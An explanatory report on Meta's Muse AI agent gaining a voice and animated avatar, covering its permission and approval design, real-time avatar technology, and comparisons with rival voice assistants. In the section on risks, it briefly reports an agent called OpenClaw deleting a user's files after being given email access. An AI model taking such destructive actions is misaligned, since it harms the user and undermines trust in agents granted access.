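# Meta's Muse voice avatars, rival AI voice modes, and the concerns about AI agents with a face

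## What did Meta launch in November 2026?

On 5 November 2026, Meta announced in *Give Your Muse a Voice* (2026) that users of Muse, its personal AI agent, could now talk to the agent out loud and watch an animated character talk back. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for its user, such as sending an email or buying something, as well as answering questions. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had launched Muse in the United States on 8 September as an app with a chat screen that looks much like a text thread.

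A voice mode lets people use an AI assistant through live spoken conversation. The animated character is an avatar, a human or non-human figure that represents the AI on screen. An AI is embodied when it has a visible body or face, even if only on a phone screen. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, called the November feature "muse voice" in a post on X, which Gangwar (2026) reproduced in *Meta's Muse AI agent gets a voice chat mode*. Muse Voice is a convenient name for the speech and moving face together.

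Meta uses the name Muse for several things. Muse Spark is an AI model that came out in April 2026, months before the agent. Meta also has an older general assistant, Meta AI, with its own app. On 12 May, about six months before Muse Voice, Meta gave that app voice conversations in which users could interrupt, change the subject or switch languages (update to *Introducing Muse Spark*, 2026). The November launch added a voice and a moving face to the agent, a separate product that can access a user's email and spend the user's money.

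### What the agent can do, and who approves it

Each user's Muse runs in Meta's cloud on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. The agent has a browser, a file system and a terminal on that machine, so it can visit websites, fill out forms and build small tools for a task, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* (2026). Muse keeps working after the user closes the app. Users can connect their email, calendar, payments and other services. Meta's launch post, *Introducing Muse*, lists examples such as selling a car for more, lowering a bill, and turning a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list. Muse also remembers details from earlier conversations and makes suggestions without being asked.

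Software with that much access can do damage. In a well-known example, Meta's Summer Yue posted that an agent called OpenClaw had deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email, according to Axios's *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). To guard against this, Meta runs a second program, Sentinel, on the same virtual machine as Muse but separate from it. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for a decision. Nothing Muse does reaches the internet without this check.

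Users decide in advance what Muse can do. Reading and writing are separate permissions, so a user can let Muse read their mail without letting it send any. A permission can also cover just one task, service, transaction or period of time. Meta says Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. Passwords and card details go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. For purchases, the payment service Link can generate a single-use card number. Users can read a full record of what Muse has done and what it plans to do.

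It isn't entirely clear how often Muse asks users for approval. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small step start approving by reflex. Muse therefore does lower-risk tasks without asking if the user has authorised them before, and asks for approval on sensitive ones. That seems a reasonable compromise, but the protection depends on which tasks Meta classes as sensitive and on what the user agreed to weeks earlier.

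Users' privacy in Muse depends partly on its design and partly on Meta's promises. Muse has no ads, and Meta says it does not pass conversations or stored data to its ad systems. By default, Meta may use people's interactions to train its models, but users can opt out. In *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, The Next Web pointed out that the advertising commitment is a policy that Meta could revoke and that nothing in the system enforces. TechRepublic, citing WIRED, reports that Meta acknowledges it could technically access a user's virtual machine, although company rules forbid it. At launch, Meta said that before the end of 2026 it would release a version with a key that only the user holds. Privacy also matters for the voice feature because people tend to say things in relaxed conversation that they would not bother to type.

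Muse is free for what Meta considers ordinary use, and people who want more can pay $20 a month for the Power plan or $100 for Maximum. Wang told Axios that the free tier should cover "the vast majority of users" and that the subscriptions help pay for computing. He also said the company was exploring ways to earn money from commerce. In September, Muse was available on iPhones, Android phones, the web and WhatsApp. The launch post limits the service to the US and gives no minimum age.

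### From the Connect preview to the rollout

When Muse launched, users could already name their agent, create a figure for it as a sort of avatar, and adjust how it communicated. Two weeks later, Meta showed the avatar in live conversation at Connect, its annual showcase for devices and software. Meta's *Save the Date* had scheduled the event for 23 and 24 September at the company's campus in Menlo Park, California.

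Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, demonstrated the feature on stage by talking with his own Muse, a character named Agrippa who wears a white robe and a laurel wreath. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 describes the demonstration in *能和Muse打视频电话了！* (2026) and reports that Zuckerberg credited a new model that generates the animation in real time as Muse talks. He also said that users would be able to describe the kind of voice they wanted and adjust its speed and accent. He described talking to Muse as efficient, fun and cute. Cuteness is an unusual selling point for software that handles email, and it suggests that Meta wanted people to enjoy the character for its own sake.

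The public version followed six weeks later. A user opens the Muse app and taps a phone icon in the top right corner of the conversation screen, and a call begins. The user can then have:

- the voice alone, with no picture
- the avatar beside the written conversation
- the avatar on the full screen, for what Meta calls talking face to face

Users can switch between hundreds of voices at any time. Meta suggests the energy of a New Yorker or the flair of a pirate. Users can also interrupt Muse while it is speaking. Replies begin in a little under a second, according to figures from Meta that IT之家, another Chinese outlet, relayed in *Meta给AI装上“脸”和“嗓子”* (2026).

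The default avatar is a cartoon character nicknamed Jolly. Users can replace it with a person, an animal or another character, and they began doing so immediately. Wang's Muse is Euler, a small white dog in a green coat. One user on X turned theirs into Rem, a blue-haired anime character, and posted a recording of the call. According to IT之家, users can also make the avatar dance and share the result on Instagram, Facebook or WhatsApp. This choice of avatars matters for the concerns discussed later, because "an AI with a face" can mean a cartoon dog or a realistic human, and there is no reason to assume the two affect people in the same way.

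Meta launched Muse Voice on phones, the web and the Mac, for US users only. Canadians could not get the agent at all because Muse was still missing from the country's App Store, as Blake (2026) noted in *Meta's Muse Gets Real-Time Voice and Expressive Avatars, Not in Canada Yet*. Meta did not give a user count in its announcement.

### How Meta describes the face

The feature uses Muse Realtime Voice for the speech and Muse Realtime Avatar for the picture. In *Give Your Muse a Voice*, Meta writes, "Speak to your Muse, as you do with real people." Wang told his followers that they could "phone call and video chat" with their Muse. He said he had asked his own for advice on a difficult situation and called it "sage and calm as always", adding a heart.

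Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. Wang's post is a mild, cheerful example. He was selling a product and probably half joking, so the post is poor evidence of how ordinary users feel about Muse and better evidence of how Meta would like them to talk about it.

Meta says in the announcement that the avatar reacts while you talk, "so you can tell it's following along." A person's nod or raised eyebrow gives some evidence of understanding, because a listener usually has to understand something to react at the right moment. But a system could in principle time a nod from the rhythm of a voice without understanding a word. The announcement includes no test of whether the avatar looks any different when Muse has misunderstood, so users have little reason to treat an attentive face as a sign that Muse understood their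 instructions. If they wrongly assume it did, a chatbot would give them a bad answer, but an agent could make a wrong booking.

### A mock interview, from start to finish

One of Meta's official demonstrations, described by 智东西, combines a conversation with an errand. A woman asks Muse to play a hiring manager so that she can practise for a job interview, and to email the recruiter afterwards to confirm the date. Her Muse, wearing a cowboy hat, asks about her background, and she mentions ten years in sales, an MBA and a coffee business she started. Muse then suggests that she lead with the coffee business, because founding it shows "ownership", a willingness to take responsibility.

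The published description ends with that advice and does not mention the email going out. Meta's launch post says Muse should check with her before it sends anything, but Meta does not specify how this works during a call. The company encourages people to give Muse jobs while they are out walking or have their hands full, and says Muse will handle them in the background as they talk. Someone whose phone is in a coat pocket cannot read a draft on the screen. Muse might read the message aloud and wait for a yes, or hold it until the user next looks at the app. These are quite different safeguards, because people agree to things less carefully in conversation than when they have the text and a button in front of them.

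Still, within a few minutes of the demonstration, one character in a cowboy hat has to play a stranger, coach the user and write to a real recruiter on her behalf. The screen doesn't have to change when the character switches from role-play to taking real actions.

Meta's second film follows a similar pattern in a kitchen, where the user and Muse discuss what to eat. Muse suggests restaurants, offers a recipe that combines Italian and Mexican cooking, and brings up pasta, cheese and other ingredients as products. Then it mentions that the user's friend Kristen Kish runs a restaurant nearby, and asks whether to invite her over to cook. The chat has moved from dinner to shopping to a possible message to a friend, and this time Muse suggested the last step. Muse asks first, which fits the approval rules, but the films don't show how much a friendly face and a pleasant conversation change a person's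 answer.

Wang's sticky situation was also a rehearsal. He told Euler to play his boss, who had called him in for posting too many memes on X. Wang said he was using humour to promote Muse, and the dog asked whether he did it on work time and whether people might take the posts as endorsements by the company. It ended by sensibly advising him to keep Muse fun, make clear that the posts were personal, add a disclaimer and post outside work hours. As in this conversation, people can use Muse Voice purely for company or to talk something through, without giving it a task.

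That makes it harder to say what kind of product this is. An AI companion is an AI product that people design or use for an ongoing social or emotional relationship. Meta presents Muse as a way to get things done, and most of its features fit that description. The outlet 智东西 interprets the November update as an attempt to add a sense of companionship so that people will let Muse handle their shopping and travel while they chat, though Meta has not described it that way. But the definition also covers how people use a product, so someone who calls the same character every evening to talk about their day is using it as an AI companion.

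### The glasses and the Charm

Meta wants to extend these conversations beyond the phone, and said in the November announcement that voice conversations were "coming soon" to its AI glasses and a new device, the Muse Charm. Meta does not say in that sentence whether the animated face will come too.

Meta had planned to support the glasses since the September launch. At Connect, it said Muse would use the view from the glasses, so a wearer could look at a product, a flyer or a list and ask Muse to do something about it. On Meta's October earnings call, Zuckerberg said he hoped the glasses would spread the use of Muse and bring in money from software and subscriptions. That fits a product without advertising, which needs other sources of revenue.

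The Charm is a separate gadget small enough for a keychain. Meta unveiled it on the same evening as the talking avatar, at an event covered in *Mark Zuckerberg predicts Muse will become a "personal superintelligence" for billions* (Fried, 2026). Meta's AI group developed it with a new design lab under Alan Dye, who used to run interface design at Apple, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts Dedicated ‘Charm’ Device for Using Muse AI* (2026). TechRadar's *Meta's one more thing?* called it a portable Muse companion and compared it to a Tamagotchi, the 1990s virtual pet that children had to look after. The comparison suits a character carried on a keychain, but Muse, unlike a Tamagotchi, can have access to a user's email.

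## How does the avatar speak and move in real time?

In a technical post during the Connect event in September, Meta explained how Muse Realtime Voice, the AI model behind the avatar's speech, works with Muse Realtime Avatar, the model behind its picture. 智东西 summarised the post when the feature came out, and IT之家 reported Meta's figures for picture size and delay.

### From speech tokens to a talking face

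Voice assistants used to work as a chain of separate programs. One program transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a third program read the reply aloud. Adding a face required a fourth program to match lip movements to the finished audio. Each program had to wait for the one before it. The transcript also dropped most of the speaker's tone, so a delighted "Great" and a sarcastic one looked the same in text.

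Muse Realtime Voice instead generates speech tokens, small units that a model produces one after another, much as a chatbot produces pieces of words. To get speech tokens, engineers first train a compressor that replaces each short slice of sound with one or more numbers from a fixed list. A second of recorded speech may contain 16,000 or more measurements of the sound wave but far fewer tokens, so a model can generate the tokens fast enough for a live call. According to IT之家, Muse's voice model generates what to say and how to say it at the same time.

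A reply then takes these steps:

1. The user speaks, and the system processes the sound.
2. Muse Realtime Voice generates speech tokens for the reply.
3. Software turns those tokens into audible speech.
4. Muse Realtime Avatar uses the same tokens to generate the lips, facial expression and body movement.
5. The system adds an invisible watermark to the video and streams sound and picture to the user.

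In the fourth step, the avatar model receives the tokens that set the voice's tone, so it doesn't have to wait for a finished recording and infer the mood from it. For example, if Muse asks "You missed your flight?" in a worried voice, the tokens that make the voice sound worried also go to the avatar model, which can draw the brows together on the same syllable.

The research system *X-Streamer* links voice and face even more closely. It turns a single portrait into a live video caller using two parts, a Thinker and an Actor. The Thinker, built on a pretrained language and speech model, processes what the user says. The Actor produces text, sound and video together using the Thinker's hidden states, the numbers a model computes on the way to its output. Those numbers can include information that is missing from the spoken words. If speech tokens are the only link between voice and face in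 Muse, the face can reflect how Muse is talking but nothing else the agent has computed, such as a low probability that it has found the right hotel.

### Drawing 25 frames a second

The video is 448 pixels wide and 768 high, a portrait shape that suits a phone. It runs at 25 frames a second, or one every 40 milliseconds. Each frame has about 344,000 pixels, a sixth of the number in a full high-definition frame, so the model has to produce 8.6 million pixels every second throughout the call.

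Frame rate and delay are separate problems. A system could take half a second to make each frame and still show 25 a second if it worked on many frames at once, just as a car factory can finish a car every minute although each car takes a day. Many video models generate frames in small batches. At 25 frames a second, a batch of five lasts 200 milliseconds on screen, so the model must finish each batch within that time or the picture will freeze. Larger batches can be more efficient, but the user waits longer for the first one.

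A live system can't use speech that hasn't been generated yet, either. Software that animates a finished soundtrack has the whole sentence, so it can start raising a hand before the word that the gesture emphasises. Many gesture generators rely on future speech in this way and are slow to run, according to *MIBURI* (Mughal, 2026). MIBURI itself uses only the speech so far to generate gestures and facial expressions in time with live dialogue, as tokens with codes for different parts of the body. Muse may have a small advantage. If its voice model generates tokens faster than the user hears them, the avatar model can receive the end of a phrase slightly before the user hears it.

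Long calls are harder than short ones because live video models usually build each new stretch of video on the previous one, so small errors can accumulate until the face no longer looks like the same character. 智东西 quotes a user who sometimes talks to Muse for over an hour. With the avatar on, a one-hour call requires 90,000 consecutive frames.

*TalkingMachines*, a paper by Low and Wang, describes a comparable system from Character.AI, a company that lets people chat with AI characters. The system is adapted from a pretrained video model with 18 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Stored at two bytes each, those parameters alone take up 36 gigabytes, more memory than an ordinary phone has, so a model of that size has to run in a data centre and send its pictures over the internet. The accounts of Meta's post give no parameter count for Muse Realtime Avatar,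 which could be bigger or much smaller.

### The invisible watermark

The watermark lets someone trace a video back to its source. Such marks generally change pixels very slightly, in a pattern that software can detect but people can't see. Meta encourages users to share clips on its social networks, and the watermark could help people who see them later, especially if the avatar looks like a real person. It does little for the person on the call, who has just tapped a button to talk to an AI.

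How much the watermark helps depends on details that 智东西 does not report. It is useful only to people who have the detector, and Meta may or may not let outsiders use it. Cropping, compression and screen recording can weaken some watermarks, and at least one early user shared a call on X by recording the screen. 智东西 describes a watermark only on the video, so a clip of Muse's voice alone might carry no mark. Viewers with no reason to be suspicious also won't think to check for a mark they can't see.

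### A delay of 22 frames

Latency is the delay between the end of the user's speech and the start of the AI's response. Meta puts it at about 870 milliseconds for the first sound and picture, or roughly 22 frames of video.

People respond much faster than Muse. In a 2009 study, Tanya Stivers and colleagues timed answers to yes-or-no questions in ten languages and found a typical gap of about 200 milliseconds. Muse takes a little over four times as long. Even Danish speakers, the slowest in the study, averaged just under half a second.

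People manage this by preparing their reply while the other person is still talking. Even a one-word answer takes longer than 200 milliseconds to prepare, so listeners must predict how a sentence will end. A system that waits for silence before it starts work can't reply as quickly. It also has to distinguish the end of a turn from a pause for thought. Someone might say "Book me a flight to Boston on", stop to look at a calendar, and then add "Thursday". A system that responds after a third of a second of silence will cut that person off, but one that waits a full second will make every exchange sluggish. Some users have complained that Muse interrupts them mid-sentence. One would expect this mistake from a system tuned for speed, though the complaints don't establish the cause.

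A full-duplex system can listen and speak at the same time, so it doesn't have to take strict turns. OpenAI has adopted this design. Muse has some of the same abilities, since users can interrupt it and the avatar reacts while they talk. But a much simpler system can also handle interruptions by stopping playback as soon as the microphone picks up a voice, so being able to interrupt Muse doesn't show that its voice model is full-duplex.

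The 870 milliseconds have to cover detecting that the user has finished speaking, generating the first tokens, producing the first sound and frames, and sending everything over the network. IT之家 gives only the total and doesn't specify whether it is an average or a good result on a fast connection. A user with weak mobile reception will probably wait longer.

The figure also measures only when a reply starts, which for an agent can be long before the job is done. Muse might say "Let me look" in under a second and then spend several minutes comparing flights. It isn't clear which model does the comparing. In October Meta released Muse Wonder, a family of models designed for long-running tasks and better memory between conversations, and said it would use them in Muse, starting with subscribers. It's plausible that a fast voice model keeps the conversation going while a slower, more capable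 model does the work. Meta's promise of background work during calls is consistent with that arrangement but doesn't confirm it.

### Why a moving face makes the wait easier

On a phone call, nearly a second of silence could mean that the other person is thinking, that they are offended or that the line has dropped. In person, the reason is usually obvious, because someone about to answer breathes in, glances away or raises their eyebrows first. An avatar can fill its 22 frames of silence with similar movements. It can also react while the user is still talking, so it has already responded in some way by the time they stop.

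The wait is just as long with the avatar, but judging from how people converse, the user should have less reason to say "Hello?" and talk over the answer. Meta's announcement doesn't compare callers with and without the avatar, so nobody outside the company can tell how well this works for Muse. It wouldn't help people who choose voice alone or who talk through glasses that don't show the face.

The avatar's reactions also have to be on time, and a late nod might be worse than none. If a user tells a joke and then mentions a funeral, a smile that comes a second late will seem like a reaction to the funeral. The reported latency covers Muse's replies, but not how quickly the avatar nods or smiles while the user is talking.

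### Teaching an avatar to listen

Listening has long been a weak point for animated characters. A model trained only on videos of people talking has few examples of how faces move when people aren't talking, so the character stiffens as soon as it stops speaking. To prevent this, Low and Wang's system switches between separate speaking and listening modes throughout the call.

In 2025 Meta published Seamless Interaction, a research project on how two people behave in conversation, with a dataset of more than 4,000 hours of recordings from over 4,000 participants. The researchers recorded both people in each pair, so the data show how a listener's face and body moved as the other person spoke. The project's models take in the speech of both people and generate the movements of one of them. If listeners in the recordings tend to nod at the end of a clause, or to go still when the speaker's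 voice drops, a model can learn that timing without anyone writing a rule for it. Some versions also take in how the other person looks and moves, which they need in order to return a smile or follow a glance.

Meta also gave these models controls for how expressive the avatar is while it speaks or listens. A designer can set these controls directly, or a speech model can set them through its output, so that a sombre reply comes with smaller movements. How attentive an avatar looks is therefore partly a design decision.

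The models output codes for the motion of the face and body, and other software uses the codes to make a flat video or to animate Codec Avatars, Meta's 3D figures for virtual reality. Separating the movement from the appearance would suit Muse very well. There is no footage of a small white dog in a green coat having a conversation to train a model on, but software could in principle give the dog a human listener's nod.

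It isn't clear whether Muse works this way. Meta doesn't mention Seamless Interaction in the November announcement, and 智东西 and IT之家 don't connect the two in their accounts of the technology. Meta probably reused such relevant research, but large companies often have several teams working on the same problem, and a different team may have developed Muse Realtime Avatar.

The shared speech tokens explain how the avatar's face moves while Muse is talking, but not while the user is talking, because Muse then has no words to turn into tokens. A convincing nod could come from the voice model, if it keeps generating tokens for silence with some information about mood attached, or from the avatar model, if it receives the user's speech directly.

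### Does Muse watch the user's face?

Wang's phrase "video chat" suggests a call in which each side sees the other. In its own description, Meta says the avatar reacts as it "listens and speaks" but does not mention the user's camera. Sound alone would be enough for much of what Meta describes, since pauses, pitch and laughter reveal a good deal about a speaker's mood. Muse would need a camera to return a silent smile. A camera could also help it pick out words in a noisy room, as some research systems do by tracking the speaker's lips.

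Users can tell whether Muse is using the camera during a call, because recent iPhones and Android phones show a small green indicator when an app does. If the indicator stays off, Muse is working from sound. If it comes on, it matters whether Meta keeps the video and trains on it by default, since a recording of someone's face while they talk through a problem reveals more than a transcript.

The origin of the training data is just as unclear. Meta doesn't explain in its announcement whether the hundreds of voices it offers come from paid actors, other recordings or a model that generates them. It also doesn't identify the people, if any, whose expressions it used to train the avatar to look interested.

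## How do rival voice modes compare?

When Meta added calls to Muse in November 2026, people could already have spoken conversations with ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Amazon's Alexa+ and Apple's Siri, none of which has a face.

Launch coverage tends to conflate how well the conversation flows, what the assistant can do in other apps while you talk, and whether it has a face. Gangwar, for example, told readers they could talk to Muse and "have it do the work while you sit back and relax". Muse had been doing the work since September, and the November update added voice conversation and the moving face. The distinction is easier to see with ChatGPT and Claude. In July 2026 ChatGPT became much better at conversation but did not gain the ability to act in other apps. Claude gained that ability two weeks later, with no announced change to how it converses.

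### Full-duplex conversation in ChatGPT

OpenAI has used three designs for ChatGPT Voice, according to *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), its launch post for the newest. The first was a chain of separate programs, like other early voice assistants. The second, Advanced Voice Mode, took in and produced sound within a single model, which made replies faster. But it was still turn-based and relied on silence, so even background noise could make it interrupt.

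GPT-Live, the family of voice models that OpenAI released on 8 July, is full-duplex. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, compares this to a telephone call, in which both people can talk at once, and the older design to a walkie-talkie. Many times a second, GPT-Live chooses whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt, or call a tool such as web search.

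A full-duplex model can stay quiet when the user's sentence is unfinished, as in "Book me a flight to Boston on". If it starts speaking too early, it still receives the next word, "Thursday", and can stop.

GPT-Live also produces short acknowledgements such as "mhmm" and "got it" while the user is talking. OpenAI says this is "so you know it's following along", and Meta described its avatar's expressions in almost the same words. An "mhmm" is no better proof of understanding than a nod, though users can hear it with the phone in a pocket.

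Full-duplex conversation makes some new mistakes possible because the model can talk while the user is still speaking, whereas a turn-based model waits for the user to finish. In *Introducing GPT‑Live*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) described using a preview version for several weeks. He found it very impressive and once talked to it for an hour while walking his dog, but it kept interrupting him to laugh at things he hadn't meant as jokes, including a question about where owls hide before dusk. He found this "rude and condescending" and reported it, and OpenAI seems to have made it rarer.

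A full-duplex model still has to judge whether a pause is an invitation to speak, and it still gets this wrong, although *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* argues that the design makes it redundant to guess whether a speaker has finished. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Voice*, warned in early December that long pauses and background noise could set off a reply, and that the assistant might answer when people in the room were talking to each other. Wrong guesses do less harm in a full-duplex system because the user can keep talking and the model can fall silent.

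### Handing hard questions to a stronger model

A model that makes decisions many times a second has little time to reason about any of them. OpenAI's GPT-Live therefore runs the conversation and passes anything that needs search, careful reasoning or several steps to a larger model.

If someone asks which of two heat pumps suits an old house, GPT-Live sends the question to the larger model and keeps talking, perhaps asking how many rooms there are, then gives the answer when it arrives. The two models share the conversation's context but run separately, so OpenAI can replace the larger one without rebuilding the voice. At launch the larger model was GPT-5.5. On 23 September OpenAI made its three GPT-6 models available for this role, according to *OpenAI just upgraded ChatGPT Voice in three ways* (Hall, 2026).

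OpenAI's test results show how much the handover matters. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Advanced Voice Mode answered 0.7 per cent of questions correctly and GPT-Live-1 answered 75.2 per cent. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score rose from 45.3 to 84.2 per cent. Most of that improvement presumably comes from GPT-5.5, and it is little evidence of whether GPT-Live is pleasant to talk to.

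To test conversation itself, OpenAI had people hold matched conversations of five to ten minutes with the old and new systems. They preferred GPT-Live-1 to the old system about 76 per cent of the time, and the smaller version for free users 69 per cent of the time. That is a clear improvement, but the old system was weak. Willison had mostly given up on it because its model was so dated, with knowledge that ended some time in 2024. As The Batch pointed out, OpenAI compared GPT-Live only with its own predecessor, so these numbers don't help someone choose between ChatGPT and Muse.

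### Who can act during a call?

GPT-Live was skilled at conversation, but at its July launch it could not access connected apps or plugins (Thurrott, 2026), so it could not send an email. It also lacked live video and screen sharing.

Anthropic took the opposite route with Claude. From 23 July, according to Anthropic's *Think through hard problems in voice mode* (2026), people could talk to its more capable Opus and Sonnet models as well as the small, fast Haiku, and could use connected tools such as Gmail and Slack by voice. A user could ask Claude to move a meeting, draft an email or create a document in Notion. In *Anthropic оновлює голосовий режим Клода*, a Ukrainian report on the update, Сизов (2026) called this a big difference from OpenAI's voice mode, which still couldn't use such tools. Сизов also noted that Anthropic had not changed the voice model, so users might see no improvement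 in how it handled interruptions.

eWeek's *Claude Voice Mode Adds Opus, Sonnet, and 11 Languages* confirmed that Claude's voice mode remained turn-based. By default, Claude replies at natural pauses. People in noisy places can switch to push-to-talk, in which Claude receives only what they say while holding down a button. This method is rather old-fashioned but reliable, because the user decides when a turn ends.

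ChatGPT Voice gained the ability to do much of what Muse does through two updates. In late July, OpenAI brought GPT-Live to its desktop apps for Mac and Windows, where paying users could direct tasks on their computers by voice (Rao, 2026, *ChatGPT Voice can now supercharge your desktop tasks*). On 23 September, it opened voice to plugins, including email, calendar and Slack, and to ChatGPT Work, a cloud agent. Users can ask ChatGPT Work by voice to produce documents and spreadsheets or operate a browser, and it can continue in text if they hang up before it has finished.

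Google moved in the same direction with Gemini Live, the voice mode in its Gemini app. Around August, TechRadar's *Gemini Live just got a major upgrade* reported that it could "finally handle interruptions". On 15 September, Google released two new voice models, which *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026) called the company's most advanced for live dialogue. *Google's new speech model Gemini 3.8 Live supports real-time reasoning* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that these models can use outside software in the background during a conversation. The Extended Thinking version went into Gemini Live the same day, according to *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep* (Li, 2026).

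It is harder to establish whether Gemini Live is full-duplex. Rao wrote in July that, unlike GPT-Live, it could not speak, listen and coordinate tasks at the same time, while The Batch credited it with "continuous conversation". Google claimed in September that its new models could reason while talking, which is different from listening while talking.

Google's Gemini Spark is a closer equivalent to Muse than Gemini Live is. Spark is a personal agent that runs around the clock and manages tasks without waiting for a request, according to Google's description as reposted by Ubirata Online. Muse is also an agent, now with a voice, while Gemini Live is a voice mode that has gained some tools.

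Amazon launched Alexa+, a version of Alexa built on large language models, in February 2025. From the start it could book restaurants, call a car or order food through partners such as OpenTable and Uber. Apple's Siri has long been able to send messages, make calls and set reminders by voice. In 2025 it was poor at open-ended conversation, though it could pass some questions to ChatGPT. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would support a new version of Siri. Speakers and phones sold in late 2026 will probably have newer versions of both assistants than the 2025 ones described here.

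| | Muse Voice (November 2026) | ChatGPT Voice (early December 2026) | Gemini Live (November 2026) | Claude voice mode (July 2026 update) | Alexa+ (2025 launch) | Siri (iOS 26, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-duplex or turn-based | Unclear; users can interrupt | Full-duplex | Unclear; users can interrupt | Turn-based | Turn-based | Turn-based |
| Other apps during a call | Email, calendar, payments, websites | Email, calendar, Slack and other plugins; documents and a browser through ChatGPT Work | Outside tools, in the background | Gmail, Google Calendar, Slack, Canva, Notion | Bookings, rides and food orders through partners | Messages, calls, reminders, actions that app makers provide |
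| Camera | No camera use announced | Only in the older Advanced mode, which ends on 11 December | Camera and screen sharing | None in the July announcement | Cameras on Echo Show displays | Separate Visual Intelligence feature |
| On screen | Animated avatar, chat or both | Text of the reply, plus cards for weather, sport and maps | Abstract animation | Chat screen without a face | Blue light or animation | Glow around the edge of the screen |
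| Price and availability | Free, or $20 or $100 a month; US only | Free with limits, more on paid plans; worldwide | Free in the Gemini app | Free with Haiku and one connected app, more on paid plans; beta | Free with Amazon Prime, otherwise $19.99 a month; US | Included with Apple devices |

### Cameras, recordings and call limits

Unlike Muse, Gemini Live has no face, but it can use the user's camera to see. Meta hasn't announced any visual input for Muse. *Meta prepares screen viewing and web voice calls for Muse* (Shabanov, 2026) reported in September that Meta was working on calls from a web browser and lasting access to the user's screen. The browser calls arrived in November, but Meta's announcement doesn't mention screen viewing.

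OpenAI wrote in July that it hoped to bring video and screen sharing to GPT-Live soon, but in early December GPT-Live in the ChatGPT phone app still had neither. Anyone who wanted to show ChatGPT a broken tap had to switch back to Advanced Voice Mode, which OpenAI plans to retire on 11 December. Unless OpenAI adds video to GPT-Live first, phone users will have to send still photos. Mac users have a partial substitute, because they can say "Take a look at this" in the desktop app to share the window in front of them.

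OpenAI keeps audio clips from voice conversations for 30 days and doesn't train models on them unless the user agrees, though it may train on the transcripts under a separate setting. Since 31 July it has put an inaudible watermark in GPT-Live's speech and offered a public tool that checks files for it. With Muse's video watermark, it is unclear whether outsiders can detect it or whether a clip of the voice alone carries any mark.

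OpenAI also limits voice use by time. Subscribers to its Go and Plus plans get three hours in any 24, and those on the $100 plan get 15 hours. Some corporate customers pay five cents a minute, or $3 an hour. Anthropic counts voice towards a user's ordinary limits. Meta's announcement gives no limit on the length of calls, even though every Muse call with the avatar on needs continuous video as well as speech. If those calls cost Meta close to what OpenAI charges, people who talk to Muse for an hour a day without paying will be expensive to serve.

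### One dinner, two assistants

Suppose a woman is making bread and decides to have her friend Dana over on Friday. She wants to find a recipe that uses up some leeks, check that she is free, and send Dana an invitation. She has already connected her calendar and email.

With ChatGPT Voice, she first rambles about leeks while GPT-Live says "mhmm" once or twice. It passes the recipe search to a larger model and, during the search, asks whether Dana eats meat. She interrupts to say that Dana is allergic to nuts. The recipe appears as text in the chat, the calendar shows Friday is free, and ChatGPT drafts the email.

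At this point she has to wash the flour off her hands, because ChatGPT shows any action that needs approval on the screen, with buttons to approve or decline. According to OpenAI's help page, she can't approve it by voice. That is annoying, but she also sees the address and notices that ChatGPT has picked Dana the plumber.

With Muse, most of the evening's planning would go much the same way, except that a cartoon character would react to the leeks. Muse might suggest the invitation before she thought of it, as it did in Meta's kitchen film. It could also visit a shop's website and, with her permission, order the missing ingredients. Meta says Muse must check with her before sending the email, but hasn't explained whether a spoken "yes" is enough during a call. If it is, she can keep kneading, though the invitation may go to the plumber by mistake. Otherwise, she would have to stop and wash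 her hands to approve the email with Muse too.

The two products can do nearly the same things for her, and none of those things depend on the face. How each product requests approval affects the outcome more than how it looks, unless a friendly face makes her more likely to approve.

Claude could also check Friday and draft the message, one turn at a time. She would probably notice the stiffer conversation more than anything Claude couldn't do.

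### Tests of speed and quality

No published test compares Muse and its rivals on the same conversations. Speed is the easiest thing to compare from the companies' own figures, but even speed is hard to compare reliably.

Meta says Muse takes about 0.87 seconds to produce its first sound and picture. On 2 December, four weeks after Muse Voice came out, Google released Gemini 4 Live and gave its delay as 0.39 seconds (McNeal, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live*). Google described that as more than three times faster than Gemini 3.8 Live, which implies that the older model took at least 1.2 seconds. By the companies' own numbers, Muse was faster than Gemini 3.8 Live in November but took more than twice as long as Gemini 4 Live a month later. However, Google's figure covers only sound, while Meta's includes a picture, and the two companies may also have measured under different conditions.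 OpenAI hadn't published a delay for GPT-Live when The Batch examined it in July.

Filler also makes these latency figures look better. Gemini 3.8 Live can open with "let me check that". The measure is nearly meaningless for a full-duplex model, whose first "mhmm" may come before the user has stopped talking.

Tests of quality go further, and several come from outside the companies that make the models. Wheatley relayed Google's report of its results for the 3.8 models, adding "if Google is to be believed":

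- The Extended Thinking version scored 82.6 on a speech quality index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. That put it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-Live-1-Astra and a voice model from Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's xAI.
- Gemini 3.8 Live came first on EVA-Bench, a test of voice agents from the software company ServiceNow, and second on a ranking called Speech Agent Arena.
- The Extended Thinking version got 97.7 per cent on Big Bench Audio, which consists of reasoning questions in spoken form.
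- It scored 68.6 per cent on τ-Voice and 35.1 per cent on that test's banking section.

The τ-Voice results are the most relevant to an agent like Muse. In these tests, another AI model plays a customer who calls for help, and the agent has to talk to the customer and use software to solve the problem. An agent that sounds charming can still fail by changing the wrong booking. The model that scored 35.1 per cent failed nearly two-thirds of the banking tasks, despite record results elsewhere. Gemini 4 Live has since reached 79.6 per cent on a second version of τ-Voice, an improvement of about 14 per cent on its predecessor, according to McNeal.

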